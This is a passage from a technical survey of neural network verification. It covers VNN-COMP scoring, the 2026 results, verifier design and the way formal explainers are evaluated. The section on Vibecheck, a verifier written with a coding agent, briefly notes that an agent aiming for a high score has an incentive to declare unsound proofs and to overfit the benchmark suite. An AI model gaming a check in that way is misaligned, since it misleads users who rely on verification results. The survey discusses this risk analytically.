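The final score is the sum of the benchmark scores, so the maximum for the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026 was 2,400. Weighting the benchmarks equally prevents safeNLP, which has almost a third of all regular instances, from dominating the result, but it also makes a single answer worth far more on a small benchmark. The next table assumes that the best tool solves every instance, as happened in 2026 on all four benchmarks shown.

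| Benchmark | Instances | Value of a correct answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 12 | 8.3 | 125 |
| VGG-16 | 18 | 5.6 | 83 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 0.54 | 8.1 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

One correct answer on cersyve is worth as much as 90 correct answers on safeNLP. A single error on cersyve guarantees a score of zero, because even 11 correct answers can't offset it. nnenum found three counterexamples there but scored zero because it gave one wrong answer. The same mistake on safeNLP would have lowered its score by less than two points.

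Rescaling by the best tool also makes each score depend on which other tools take part. On the ViT benchmark, ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, so α,β-CROWN's 123 correct answers gave it a score of 61.5. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have scored 100, and Vibecheck's score would have risen from 55.5 to 90.2.

A tool gets no points for a benchmark it doesn't support. In 2026, Bright averaged 91 points across 11 regular benchmarks. NNV averaged only 61 but took part in 19, so it finished with a higher total. Brix and colleagues think this scoring rule usefully encourages developers to build general tools, but they worry that it discourages new teams.

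It also hides the strength of specialised tools. FastBATLLNN, for example, has a running time that grows only polynomially with the number of units when the number of inputs is fixed. But it handles only the type of network used in TLL Verify Bench, so it could earn at most 100 points, and Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) list it last in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*.

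### How the rules have changed

In 2020 teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had 4 to 40 processors and 16 to 756 GB of memory, so the running times were not comparable. SAIL (2020), a research group at Imperial College London that entered two tools, described the event as a friendly competition without a ranking. The organisers introduced rented machines and points the following year.

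| Rule | 2021 | 2022 | 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 10, or 1 for an easy counterexample | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answer | −100 | −100 | −150 |
| Bonus for the fastest and second-fastest tool | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | none |
| If tools disagree | majority vote | a valid counterexample decides | a valid counterexample decides |

**Machines.** In 2021 teams could choose between a machine with 48 processors and one with a V100 GPU. The 2022 options included a machine with 64 processors, one with an A10G GPU and 32 processors, and a much cheaper one for tools with modest needs. The same three machines have been available since 2023.

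When verifiers disagree, a majority vote can reward a shared mistake, since three tools that all miss a counterexample would outvote the one that finds it. A counterexample can settle the disagreement without a vote. Third place in 2021 depended on the voting method and on how the organisers measured start-up time.

In 2021 the organisers ran a simple attack on each instance and gave only 1 point for a counterexample if the attack succeeded. They dropped this rule in 2022, which simplified the scoring but means that a counterexample found in half a second now earns as many points as a proof that takes 20 minutes.

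The speed bonus relied on the noisy start-up measurements. The organisers treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal, and counted anything below one second as one second. Even so, a tool that was always 0.3 seconds behind the fastest could get 11 points per instance instead of 12, and an error in measuring its start-up time could account for the whole difference. This is probably why the organisers dropped the bonus in 2023. Start-up measurements now matter only when a tool finishes close to the time limit.

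The penalty for an unsound answer rose from 100 to 150 points in the 2023 rules, which don't explain why. The increase was probably meant to discourage such answers, but it changed the incentive only slightly. Even without a speed bonus, an uncertain answer was worth giving under the old penalty if it had a 91% chance of being right, and the threshold is now 94%.

### What other measures can tell a user

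Suppose three tools try to solve ten instances with a limit of 100 seconds each. Tool A solves instances 1 to 8 in 50 seconds each. Tool B solves instances 1 to 7 in 5 seconds each. Tool C solves only instances 9 and 10, in 20 seconds each. Which tool is best depends on the question:

| Measure | A | B | C | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition score | 100 | 87.5 | 25 | How close is the tool to the best one here? |
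| Solved within 100 seconds | 8 | 7 | 2 | How many problems can it settle in the time allowed? |
| Solved within 10 seconds | 0 | 7 | 0 | What if there is less time? |
| Average time, failures count as 100 seconds | 60 | 33.5 | 84 | How long does a query occupy the machine? |
| Average time, failures count as 1,000 seconds | 240 | 303.5 | 804 | What if failures are very costly? |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 2 | What would users of the other tools lose without it? |

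A **cactus plot** shows how many instances each tool solved within any given time limit. Each tool's curve takes its solved instances in order of running time and plots that time against the number solved so far. The curves often cross. In König's tests on CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU units, the verifier MN-BaB solved many instances sooner than its rivals, but by the one-hour limit it had solved 1,639, compared with 2,332 for BaDNB. The plot doesn't show whether two tools solved the same instances.

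Research papers often combine these measures. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses solved instances, average times and cactus plots to test an addition to α,β-CROWN's search. The addition increased the number of proofs and reduced the average time on all four benchmarks. It didn't change the number of counterexamples, because α,β-CROWN's initial attack had already found them all. Such a test shows the effect of one technique, but its results can't be compared directly with competition results because the hardware differs. The experiments used 96 processor cores and an A100 GPU, while α,β-CROWN had 32 processors and an A10G in the 2026 competition.

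A **penalised average running time** combines speed and failures by counting each failure as a multiple of the time limit. The choice of multiple can change the ranking. Tool B has a better average than A if failures count as 100 seconds, but a worse one if they count as 1,000. König counts each failure as just the time limit, which is lenient because a failed query might have needed far longer.

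**Certified accuracy** is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, such as the 66.0% in Kaulen's trial on the standard CIFAR-10 network. It is mainly useful for judging how far to trust a network. It can be used to compare verifiers only if they run on the same network and images, and finding counterexamples does not raise it.

The **marginal contribution** of a tool shows what it adds to a portfolio, a set of tools that a user runs side by side. Let s(V) be the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves. For a tool v:

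marginal contribution of v = s(V) − s(V without v)

Tools can rank very differently by marginal contribution than by number of instances solved. Among the GPU tools that König ran on MNIST networks with ReLU units, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, 2,247, but its marginal contribution was zero because each of those instances was also solved by at least one of the other two tools. MN-BaB solved 2,103 and had a marginal contribution of 18.

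Marginal contribution can understate a tool's usefulness, as it does for α,β-CROWN. If two tools solve exactly the same problems, both have a marginal contribution of zero, although a user needs one of them. König therefore also reports the **Shapley value**, which is the average of what a tool contributes when the tools are added to the portfolio one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the ten-instance example, A and B share the credit for the seven instances they both solve, so the Shapley values are 4.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 2 for C. On König's MNIST networks, α,β-CROWN had the highest value, 966, followed by MN-BaB with 903 and BaDNB with 440.

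Portfolios can also make better use of limited time. On CIFAR-10 networks, the CPU tool Neurify solved 915 instances with an hour per instance, and VeriNet solved 841. Running both tools for half an hour per instance would have solved 963 with the same total computing time.

### Tuning to each benchmark

The most serious remaining fairness problem is tuning. Many verifiers combine several methods and have dozens of settings, and choosing these well can greatly improve results. Brix and colleagues say the rules explicitly allowed teams to choose settings for each benchmark. In practice, teams could also choose them for each network, because a tool can recognise a network from features such as its size.

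Teams have used this freedom to different degrees. MN-BaB's developers selected its methods by hand for each benchmark or type of network in 2022. NNV's developers used the same approach for all properties in 2023 but adapted it to each benchmark in 2024, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. NeuralSAT's developers say it runs without tuning. A difference in score between two tools may therefore reflect better algorithms or more time spent on settings.

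A reasonable argument for allowing tuning is that it shows what a method can achieve in expert hands. A company that needs to verify one network thousands of times can also justify the time spent finding good settings. But most users don't know a tool as well as its developers do. Tuning also favours larger teams and those that proposed a benchmark, since the proposers have had the longest to study it.

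König instead ran every tool with its default settings, as an ordinary user might. On the CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU units, BaDNB solved 2,332 of 2,500 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 1,828, although α,β-CROWN had won the competition in 2021 and 2022. Tuning may explain part of the difference from the competition results, but König also used different networks, an older type of GPU and a one-hour time limit.

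Tuning also makes it harder to measure progress. A tool tuned for one year's benchmarks may do badly on another year's even if its algorithms are no weaker. Brix and colleagues suggest generating new networks as well as new properties for the final test, so that tools would have to choose their own settings. Ladner and colleagues also want less tuning in future competitions. Running each tool a second time, with the same settings on every benchmark, would be a more direct test, but it would roughly double the computing costs, which the organisers already consider high.

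## Abstract interpretation and logic-based verifiers compared

The top tools in the 2026 competition all compute bounds by some form of abstract interpretation, but most also use techniques from logic solvers. No purely logic-based verifier entered. The results therefore show which programs solve the most problems, but they are much weaker evidence about which approach is better.

### How the current tools work

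The table covers the best-known current tools. The first seven took part in 2026.

| Tool | How it computes bounds | How it splits problems | Outside solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, improved by gradient ascent | on inputs or ReLUs | Gurobi, on some benchmarks |
| Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets | its own branch and bound on the GPU | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | on inputs or ReLUs | none listed |
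| CORA | zonotopes | on inputs and ReLUs together | none listed |
| NNV | star sets | exact analysis where feasible | none listed |
| nnenum | star sets, zonotopes | exact analysis where needed | GLPK or Gurobi |
| NeuralSAT | an abstraction inside a SAT-style search | on ReLUs, learning from failed branches | Gurobi |
| Marabou | deduction from constraints | on ReLUs, as late as possible | none (it is itself an SMT solver) |

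A star set, like a zonotope, describes a set of points as a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions. In a zonotope each weight varies independently between −1 and 1, while a star set can also have linear constraints relating the weights. Take the one-input network from the first section, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.1. A star set can include the constraints that the second unit's output b is at least 0, at least x − 0.5 and at most 0.5x. These constraints give the exact range of y = x − b + 0.1, which is 0.1 to 0.6, whereas the zonotope rule gave an upper limit of 0.85. Star sets are a form of abstract interpretation, but tools that use them need a solver and take longer, because they have to solve a linear program for each limit.

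NeuralSAT is based on the design of an SMT solver. It treats the state of each undecided ReLU, active or inactive, as a true-or-false variable, and searches for a combination that allows a counterexample. After each choice it computes bounds. If these show that the choices so far rule out a counterexample, it records the combination of choices responsible and never tries that combination again. Suppose a network has 12 undecided ReLUs, and NeuralSAT finds that no counterexample exists when unit 3 is active and unit 7 is inactive. This eliminates 1,024 of the 4,096 combinations. Ordinary branch and bound might have to prove the same fact again in many branches.

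α,β-CROWN has a related technique, BICCOS, which derives linear constraints from branches it has finished and uses them to tighten the bounds on others. So a tool built on bounds has acquired a form of learning, and a tool built like an SMT solver depends on bounds.

Marabou is the clearest example of a logic-based verifier. It is built around the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints. Neither Marabou nor any tool that relies only on a mixed-integer encoding entered in 2025 or 2026, although α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright all use a mixed-integer solver for some problems.

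### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the regular track, where the maximum score was 2,400. The table leaves out ACT, SobolBox and Agate.

| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
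| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |

Kaulen and colleagues wrote that the best tools in the 2025 competition seemed to be converging on linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, and Ladner and colleagues observed the same in the 2026 report. But tools that use similar methods can score very differently. Bright implements several of the same bounding techniques as α,β-CROWN but scored less than half as much. PyRAT and CORA both use zonotopes, and PyRAT scored 758 points more. Among the three star-set tools, NNV scored more than twice as much as nnenum.

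The benchmarks that should suit logic-based methods don't show which approach is better either. On SAT ReLU, where a SAT-style search might be expected to have an advantage, three tools built on bounds matched NeuralSAT's perfect result, and CORA, which uses zonotopes, proved all 50 properties that hold. The binarised traffic-sign networks should favour SAT solvers even more, but NeuralSAT solved none of the instances, and no specialised SAT-based tool for such networks took part.

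### Why NeuralSAT fell behind PyRAT

In 2025 NeuralSAT came second with 1,430.2 of 1,600 points, and PyRAT came third with 1,228.4. NeuralSAT also led PyRAT by 1,360.1 to 1,218.5 when the organisers allowed a small tolerance for counterexamples. In 2026 PyRAT finished 88 points ahead of NeuralSAT.

The suite had grown in the meantime from 16 regular benchmarks to 24, so the change of order might seem to come from the new problems. Splitting the 2026 scores into old and new benchmarks shows that it doesn't:

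| Benchmarks | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2025: all 16 | 1,430 | 1,228 |
| 2026: the same 16, some in new versions | 1,300 | 1,427 |
| 2026: the same 16 without safeNLP and SoundnessBench | 1,300 | 1,291 |
| 2026: the 8 added to the regular track | 425 | 386 |

NeuralSAT did better than PyRAT on the added benchmarks taken together. It lost its lead on the old ones, partly because it scored zero on safeNLP and SoundnessBench, where it gave all 94 of its wrong answers. On the other 14 old benchmarks, the two tools scored almost the same.

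Of the 94 errors, 86 were on safeNLP. As an earlier section explained, most of these were probably real counterexamples with tiny faults in the input. If NeuralSAT had returned "unknown" on those 86 instances, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished about one point ahead of PyRAT overall. Third place thus depended on how NeuralSAT wrote out its counterexamples, which is unrelated to the merits of SAT-style search. The other eight errors, on SoundnessBench, are more worrying because some may be false proofs.

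Both competition reports list the same commit (exact code version) for NeuralSAT. If the listing is right, the tool itself did not get worse between the two years, but the rules, test instances and competing tools changed. Measured start-up times cast slight doubt on the listing. NeuralSAT's fell from 5.9 to 3.2 seconds on the same type of machine, while α,β-CROWN's fell only from 6.0 to 5.6. Different supporting software or a noisy measurement could also explain this.

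PyRAT gained almost 200 points on the old benchmarks. It ran on the machine with 64 processors and no GPU in 2025, and on one with a GPU in 2026. Its developers also had another year to work on it, and the published scores don't show how much each change contributed. The GPU runs may lack protection against rounding errors, which the developers promise only for runs on a CPU.

### What bounds can prove without splitting

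SuperSimple uses the same library for linear bounds as α,β-CROWN but never splits a problem, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much splitting adds. In the regular track, SuperSimple proved 544 properties, 27% of α,β-CROWN's 1,982, and found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% of α,β-CROWN's total. A simple attack therefore finds most of the counterexamples that any current tool can find, and the more elaborate techniques matter mainly for proofs.

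The 27% figure probably understates what bounds alone can do. SuperSimple got no answers on eight benchmarks, and loose bounds can't be the whole reason. On one of them, Collins RUL, even the sampling tool SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples. SuperSimple's attack should have found some of these too, so SuperSimple probably failed to run properly there. On the 16 benchmarks where it gave any correct answer, it proved 34% as many properties as α,β-CROWN. The figure rises to 41% without CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose proposers had already removed the instances that basic linear bounds can prove.

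Errors also occur in the other direction. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers were on SAT ReLU, where it also got credit for 31 proofs. If the wrong answers were false proofs, some of the credited ones may have been right only by luck. Without those 31, SuperSimple would still have 513 proofs, so the overall results would hardly change.

The two tools also differ in ways other than splitting. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU, while SuperSimple ran only on CPUs, and α,β-CROWN adds cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds) and sometimes a mixed-integer solver. Measuring the effect of splitting alone would require running α,β-CROWN on the same machine with splitting turned off.

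### Vibecheck, a verifier written with a coding agent

Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, did not exist a year earlier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI system writes while people direct it in ordinary language. It combines nearly every technique in this section, including zonotopes, star sets, optimised linear bounds and mixed-integer solving, with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that its developers think may be new.

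Vibecheck had the best score, alone or tied, on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks. It finished 65 points behind α,β-CROWN, and the traffic signs account for 39 of those points. Wehbe and Bak worked on both Vibecheck and nnenum, which Bak first published in 2021 and which came 11th. The difference between the two tools' results is therefore due more to the breadth of techniques, the use of a GPU and the amount of code that an agent can write in two months than to who built them.

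Bak has built verifiers for years, helps to organise the competition and proposed two of its benchmarks, so someone without that experience might not have done the same with a coding agent. But the competition provides most of what an agent needs. The methods are in published papers, several leading tools have public code, and thousands of test problems come in a standard format. A program can check every counterexample, and earlier results show which instances other tools can solve. An agent can therefore change the code, run the suite and see at once whether the change helped.

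The same feedback makes it easy to fit a tool to the suite. All but one of the 24 regular benchmarks had a version in the previous year's competition, so the results can't show how well Vibecheck would do on a network its developers had never seen. This doubt applies to every tool in the table, but it matters more when an agent can try many changes quickly. Brix and colleagues suggested generating new networks for the final test, which would resolve the doubt.

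A verifier must also be sound, and an agent that aims for a high score has a reason to declare properties proved. The evidence that Vibecheck is sound is fairly good. It gave no wrong answers in the regular track, although most proofs there are not directly checked. It also made no errors on SoundnessBench, which contains hidden counterexamples, and outscored α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the benchmark. Proofs that a separate program can check would be especially useful for a tool like this, since users would not need to trust the code or know who wrote it.

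### Which tools complement one another

A ranking can hide cases where a lower-placed tool solves a problem that the winner can't. König looked for such cases in a comparison first published with colleagues in 2024. The tools date from around 2022 or earlier, so the study is now mainly of historical interest, but it compared Marabou and bound-based tools under the same conditions. Each CPU tool ran with its default settings on one processor core, with 3 GB of memory and an hour per instance.

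The next table covers the MNIST networks with ReLU units, tested at nine radii from 0.004 to 0.04, which gives 22,500 instances. VeriNet and Neurify use symbolic intervals, which express bounds as formulas in the inputs. BaBSB is an early branch-and-bound tool.

| CPU tool | Instances solved | Solved by no other CPU tool |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | 15,800 | 411 |
| nnenum | 15,144 | 288 |
| Marabou | 9,457 | 784 |
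| Neurify | 8,206 | 212 |
| BaBSB | 3,716 | 103 |

Marabou solved far fewer instances than VeriNet, but nearly twice as many that no other CPU tool could solve. Its advantage came from the larger radii. At a radius of 0.012, Marabou alone solved 20 instances, fewer than Neurify or BaBSB each solved alone. Marabou may have done better at larger radii because bounds become looser as the region grows, while an exact method doesn't lose precision in this way. Larger regions also contain more counterexamples, though, and Marabou may have been good at finding those.

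Marabou solved 3,651 instances on the CIFAR-10 networks, but only 8 that no other CPU tool solved. Its strength on MNIST therefore doesn't carry over to networks with larger inputs.

A count of instances that only one tool solves can also include false proofs, because no other tool has settled those instances. König notes that leading verifiers sometimes contradict each other. The 784 instances may therefore include some errors, although nothing in the study suggests that Marabou was less reliable than the others.

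Tools from the same family can also complement each other. On the CIFAR-10 ReLU networks, BaDNB solved 250 of 2,500 instances that neither α,β-CROWN nor MN-BaB could solve, although all three combine bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. König also found this in the 2022 competition, where nnenum and another verifier, PeregriNN, both did well on fully connected networks but each solved many instances that the other missed.

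Combining tools could add much less in 2026. α,β-CROWN left only 209 of the 3,373 regular instances (6%) unsolved, so all the other tools together could add no more than that. ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the ViT benchmark cover 77 of these. A user with problems like those in the competition would gain little by running a second tool, except to check the first one's answers. But α,β-CROWN's developers had tuned it to the benchmarks, whereas König used default settings, so a user with a new network may gain more from a second tool than the 2026 figures suggest.

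### What else differs between the tools

A verifier can only solve instances on networks whose operations it supports, however good its algorithm is. In König's tests on CIFAR-10 networks with ReLU units, every CPU tool returned errors on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances, mostly because of the network's structure. Neurify solved 915 instances, which is 37% of the total but 83% of those it could process. On the MNIST networks, BaDNB solved 1,188 instances and α,β-CROWN solved 2,247, but BaDNB's other 1,312 instances all ended in errors, not timeouts.

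We can reduce this problem for 2026 by counting only the 11 regular benchmarks that Bright entered:

| Tool | Proofs on all 24 benchmarks | Proofs on Bright's 11 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,287 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,285 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 1,182 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,112 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,026 |

Bright goes from 52% to 80% of the winner's proofs, so much of the gap between Bright and α,β-CROWN in the ranking comes from the range of networks Bright supports.

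The three tools that ran without a GPU in 2026 came 9th, 11th and 12th. Whether the lack of a GPU made the comparison unfair is debatable. Bounding methods consist largely of matrix multiplications, which a GPU does very quickly, while SMT and mixed-integer solvers make long chains of decisions that are hard to run in parallel. The speed of bounding methods on GPUs is a real advantage for someone who wants the most answers for a given price, but it doesn't show that they need less computation.

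König tried to account for the difference in hardware prices by cutting the GPU tools' time limit. The study compared a small CPU machine at $0.0464 an hour with a GPU machine at $2.176 an hour, and divided the GPU tools' one-hour limit by the price ratio, 46.9, leaving about 77 seconds per instance. GPU tools were still the cheapest choice in many cases. But over all nine radii, Marabou solved the most MNIST instances that no other tool, CPU or GPU, could solve. König describes the exercise as illustrative because the result depends on the machines chosen.

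Small design decisions can have large effects that are easy to mistake for differences between methods. On one easy ACAS Xu property, nnenum finished its proof in 0.02 seconds, CORA in 0.21 and NeuralSAT in 11.3. NeuralSAT also took more than 11 seconds on other easy ACAS Xu proofs, so it probably has a fixed delay, such as a long attack before the proof begins. The delay doesn't lower the score when the time limit is 116 seconds, but it uses more than half of the 20 seconds allowed on safeNLP.

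Teams tune their tools to different degrees (see the previous section), and PyRAT can also use different modes for different benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks also matters. Sasaki (2026), reporting on ARCH-COMP, a related competition that includes neural networks in control systems, acknowledges that the compromises needed to agree on benchmarks may benefit some tools more than others.

An incomplete method loses no points for returning "unknown". A complete method is guaranteed to find an answer eventually, but this does not help if the answer would take an hour and the time limit is 100 seconds. A longer limit might change the ranking, but the 2026 results contain no runs that would show this.

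### What a controlled comparison would need

To compare the two approaches themselves, researchers would have to change one part of a verifier at a time. One experiment could vary only the search, using ordinary branch and bound, a SAT-style search that learns from failed branches, and a mixed-integer solver for the final cases. Each version would use the same code to read the networks, the same attack before every proof, and the same bounds, hardware and time limit. A second experiment could keep the search fixed and compare intervals, zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds. The test problems should come from a pool that no verifier has filtered, and at least some networks should be new to all the developers.

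No published study seems to have done all this. König kept the problems and default settings fixed, but compared complete tools that came from different teams and supported different networks. Ladner and colleagues compared complete tools whose developers had chosen the settings. Tests of a single technique, such as the study of lookahead lemmas in the previous section, are better controlled but show only that the technique helps one tool.

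The main obstacle used to be writing several verifiers to the same standard. Vibecheck suggests that this now takes much less work, since two people and a coding agent put most of the relevant techniques into one program in two months. A version that let users switch each technique on and off separately would be a good basis for the experiment.

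## Datasets and models used to test formal explainers

As of early December 2026, formal explainers seem to have no competition like VNN-COMP and no shared suite of test problems. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests how well language models find plausible explanations for observations, which need no proof, so it is not a benchmark for formal explainers despite its name.

Researchers who develop formal explainers build their own tests. They usually take a public dataset, train a model on it, choose some inputs, and give the explainer a time limit. Most tabular data comes from the UCI Machine Learning Repository and the Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. For image networks, they mostly use MNIST, CIFAR-10 or photographs of German traffic signs. These sources don't supply trained models, so two papers can use the same dataset but share no test problems.

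### The experiment that set the pattern

Much of this practice goes back to the 2018 experiment by Ignatiev and colleagues. They took 12 tabular datasets from the two collections, with 9 to 32 features and 164 to 691 rows each. On each dataset they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 units, and every network reached at least 92% accuracy. They then tried to explain the prediction for every row, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

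The explainer had 1,800 seconds per dataset and failed if it left any row unexplained. This allowed about 11 seconds per row on the smallest dataset but 2.6 on the largest. An explainer could therefore fail because a dataset had more rows, even if the predictions were no harder to explain.

CPLEX, a mixed-integer solver, found minimal explanations for all 12 datasets. Yices2, the best of the four SMT solvers tested, did so for 11. CPLEX found minimum explanations for nine datasets and Yices2 for seven.

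CPLEX did better mainly because it avoided very slow cases. On all 11 datasets that both solvers finished, Yices2's fastest minimal explanation took no longer than CPLEX's. But Yices2's slowest took longer than CPLEX's on ten of them, including *cleve*, where the times were 60.74 seconds for Yices2 and 0.60 seconds for CPLEX.

The average minimal explanation contained between 28.5% and 86.7% of the features, depending on the dataset. Explanation size also varied widely between predictions within one dataset. On *australian*, which has 14 features, explanations ranged from one feature to all 14.

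Although the image networks only had to tell two digits apart, such as 1 and 3, none of the SMT solvers explained a single MNIST image within an hour. CPLEX took less than a minute on average. The explanations contained an average of 64% of the pixels, about 500 of 784.

Both oracles in this experiment were logic-based. Ignatiev and colleagues knew of faster verifiers, including one based on abstract interpretation, but did not test them. Their algorithm needed an oracle that could add and remove constraints between queries without restarting. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that logic-based oracles are better than those based on abstract interpretation.

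### Test protocols in recent papers

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test covered here in *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, explaining random forests and boosted trees, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. In *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025) looked for explanations of such models that cover as much of the input space as possible.

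Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, 2026) also aim for wide coverage, but use small neural networks and linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a flat boundary. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, 2026) study classifiers that assign an input the most common class among the closest stored examples.

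| Study | Models tested | Data | Inputs explained | Time limit | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues (2018) | networks with 10–20 hidden units | 12 tabular datasets, MNIST | every row of the tabular datasets | 1,800 s per tabular dataset | size, time |
| Izza and colleagues (2025) | random forests, boosted trees | 12 numerical datasets for the coverage tests | 25 per dataset | 900 s per input | coverage, time, oracle calls |
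| Izza and colleagues (2026) | random forests, boosted trees | 31 tabular datasets | a random share of each dataset | 300 s per minimal explanation | size, time |
| Rocha Filho and colleagues (2026) | linear SVMs, networks with one hidden layer | 12 tabular datasets | the 75% of rows not used for training | none stated | time, range width, coverage |
| Barceló and colleagues (2026) | single nearest neighbour | MNIST in several sizes, random binary data | images and random vectors | none stated in the set-up | time |

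Both groups that worked on tree ensembles and SVMs have released their code. Izza and colleagues published two packages, RFxpl and XReason, and Rocha Filho and colleagues published GExp. Others can use the code to rerun a method, but to repeat a test exactly they also need the trained models and the list of chosen inputs.

In all five studies, a free feature can take any value in its full range, and none uses an abstract-interpretation verifier as its oracle. Papers on image networks often allow only small changes, as in Boumazouza and colleagues' example of a handwritten 7. Exact solvers are probably better suited to small tabular models with full ranges, and bounding methods to large image networks with small changes. Following the usual setup for a type of model can therefore bias a test towards one approach.

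### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

Retraining a model can change its explanations even if the data stays the same. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four networks separately on congressional voting records and explained how each one classified the same politician's record. They got four different explanations, each containing three to five votes. They compared these with a nine-vote explanation that other researchers found for a Bayesian network, and suggested that neural networks may generalise better. But the two explainers worked on different classifiers, so the comparison doesn't show which explainer finds smaller explanations.

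Two models of the same type can also work differently. In the original random forest, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. The widely used scikit-learn library instead adds up the trees' probability estimates. Izza and colleagues (2026) changed the library's code to use majority voting and tested both versions.

Both papers by Izza and colleagues report explanation sizes for majority-vote forests on seven of the same datasets. The average sizes differ by at most 1.2 features on six of the seven. On the wine dataset, which has 13 features, the average is 11.2 in the 2025 paper and 4.9 in the 2026 one. The forests or the chosen inputs may have differed, or one figure may be a misprint.

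Authors also prepare their data differently. For their coverage tests, Izza and colleagues (2025) used only numerical datasets, because their measure doesn't distinguish the values of a categorical feature. Rocha Filho and colleagues removed categorical features and merged classes when the SVM needed exactly two, so the glass dataset has six classes for the network and two for the SVM. Barceló and colleagues used MNIST in both greyscale and black and white, where a free pixel has only two possible values.

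Counting features can be ambiguous. A blood type with four possible values can be encoded as one feature or four yes-or-no features, so fixing it may add one feature to an explanation or as many as four. If an explainer treats the four features as independent, it also has to rule out people with two blood types at once.

The allowed region has an especially large effect on size. Take the three-input classifier from the first section, which predicts "positive" if 2a + b + c is at least 2, and explain its prediction at (1, 1, 1):

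| Each free input can fall to | Minimal explanations |
|---|---|
| 0 (full range) | {a} and {b, c} |
| 0.4 (radius 0.6) | {a}, {b} and {c} |
| 0.6 (radius 0.4) | the empty set |

With a radius of 0.4, the sum can't fall below 2.4, so no feature needs to be fixed. A small explanation may therefore only be the result of a small radius. The full range can also vary, because authors often take it from the smallest and largest values in their data, and a single outlier can widen it.

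The average number of fixed features over 25 inputs can also depend noticeably on which 25 are drawn, because a prediction close to the boundary between two classes usually needs more fixed features than one far from it.

A single paper can combine several protocols. Izza and colleagues (2026) state a limit of 300 seconds for a minimal explanation, but they reprint results from a 2022 paper in which one SMT run took 1,482 seconds.

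### What the measures mean

**Size** is the number of features an explanation fixes, sometimes given as a share of all features. Comparing explainers by size is fair only if they explain the same model's prediction on the same input over the same region.

**Time** is usually the average time needed to find one explanation. The **share finished** is the proportion of inputs that the tool explains within the time limit. The average can be misleading without the share finished. In one test by Izza and colleagues (2025) on the wine dataset, a basic way of encoding the problem for a solver took 88 seconds on average and an improved one took 367, but the basic encoding failed on 22 of the 25 inputs and the improved one on 20. The averages must exclude these failures, since 22 timeouts of 900 seconds would bring the basic encoding's average to at least 792 seconds. The basic encoding looks four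 times faster because its average covers only the three inputs it finished.

The number of oracle calls depends on the algorithm but not on the computer's speed. Deletion makes one call per feature. In their survey *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues also describe methods that use binary search to find the next feature to keep. If the largest explanation has k of the m features, these methods need roughly k × log₂ m calls.

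For an image of 784 pixels, deletion always needs 784 calls. Binary search needs about 190 if the explanation has 20 pixels, but about 4,800 if it has 500, which was typical in the 2018 experiment. An explainer that makes fewer calls may still be slower, because a call usually takes longer when more features are free.

**Coverage** is the share of the input space in which an explanation guarantees the prediction. An abductive explanation that fixes a continuous feature at one value covers a region of zero volume. Some explainers therefore return ranges instead of single values, and others return more general conditions.

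Kolárik and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose three inputs each lie between 0 and 4. It predicts class 1 when

ReLU(2x₁ + x₃) ≥ 4 × ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ − x₃)

At the point (1, 1, 3), the left side is 5 and the right side is 0, so the prediction is class 1. All the following conditions guarantee it, for every value of x₂:

| Type of explanation | Condition | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 | 0% |
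| Ranges, widening x₁ first | x₁ ≥ 1/6 and x₃ ≥ 3 | 24% |
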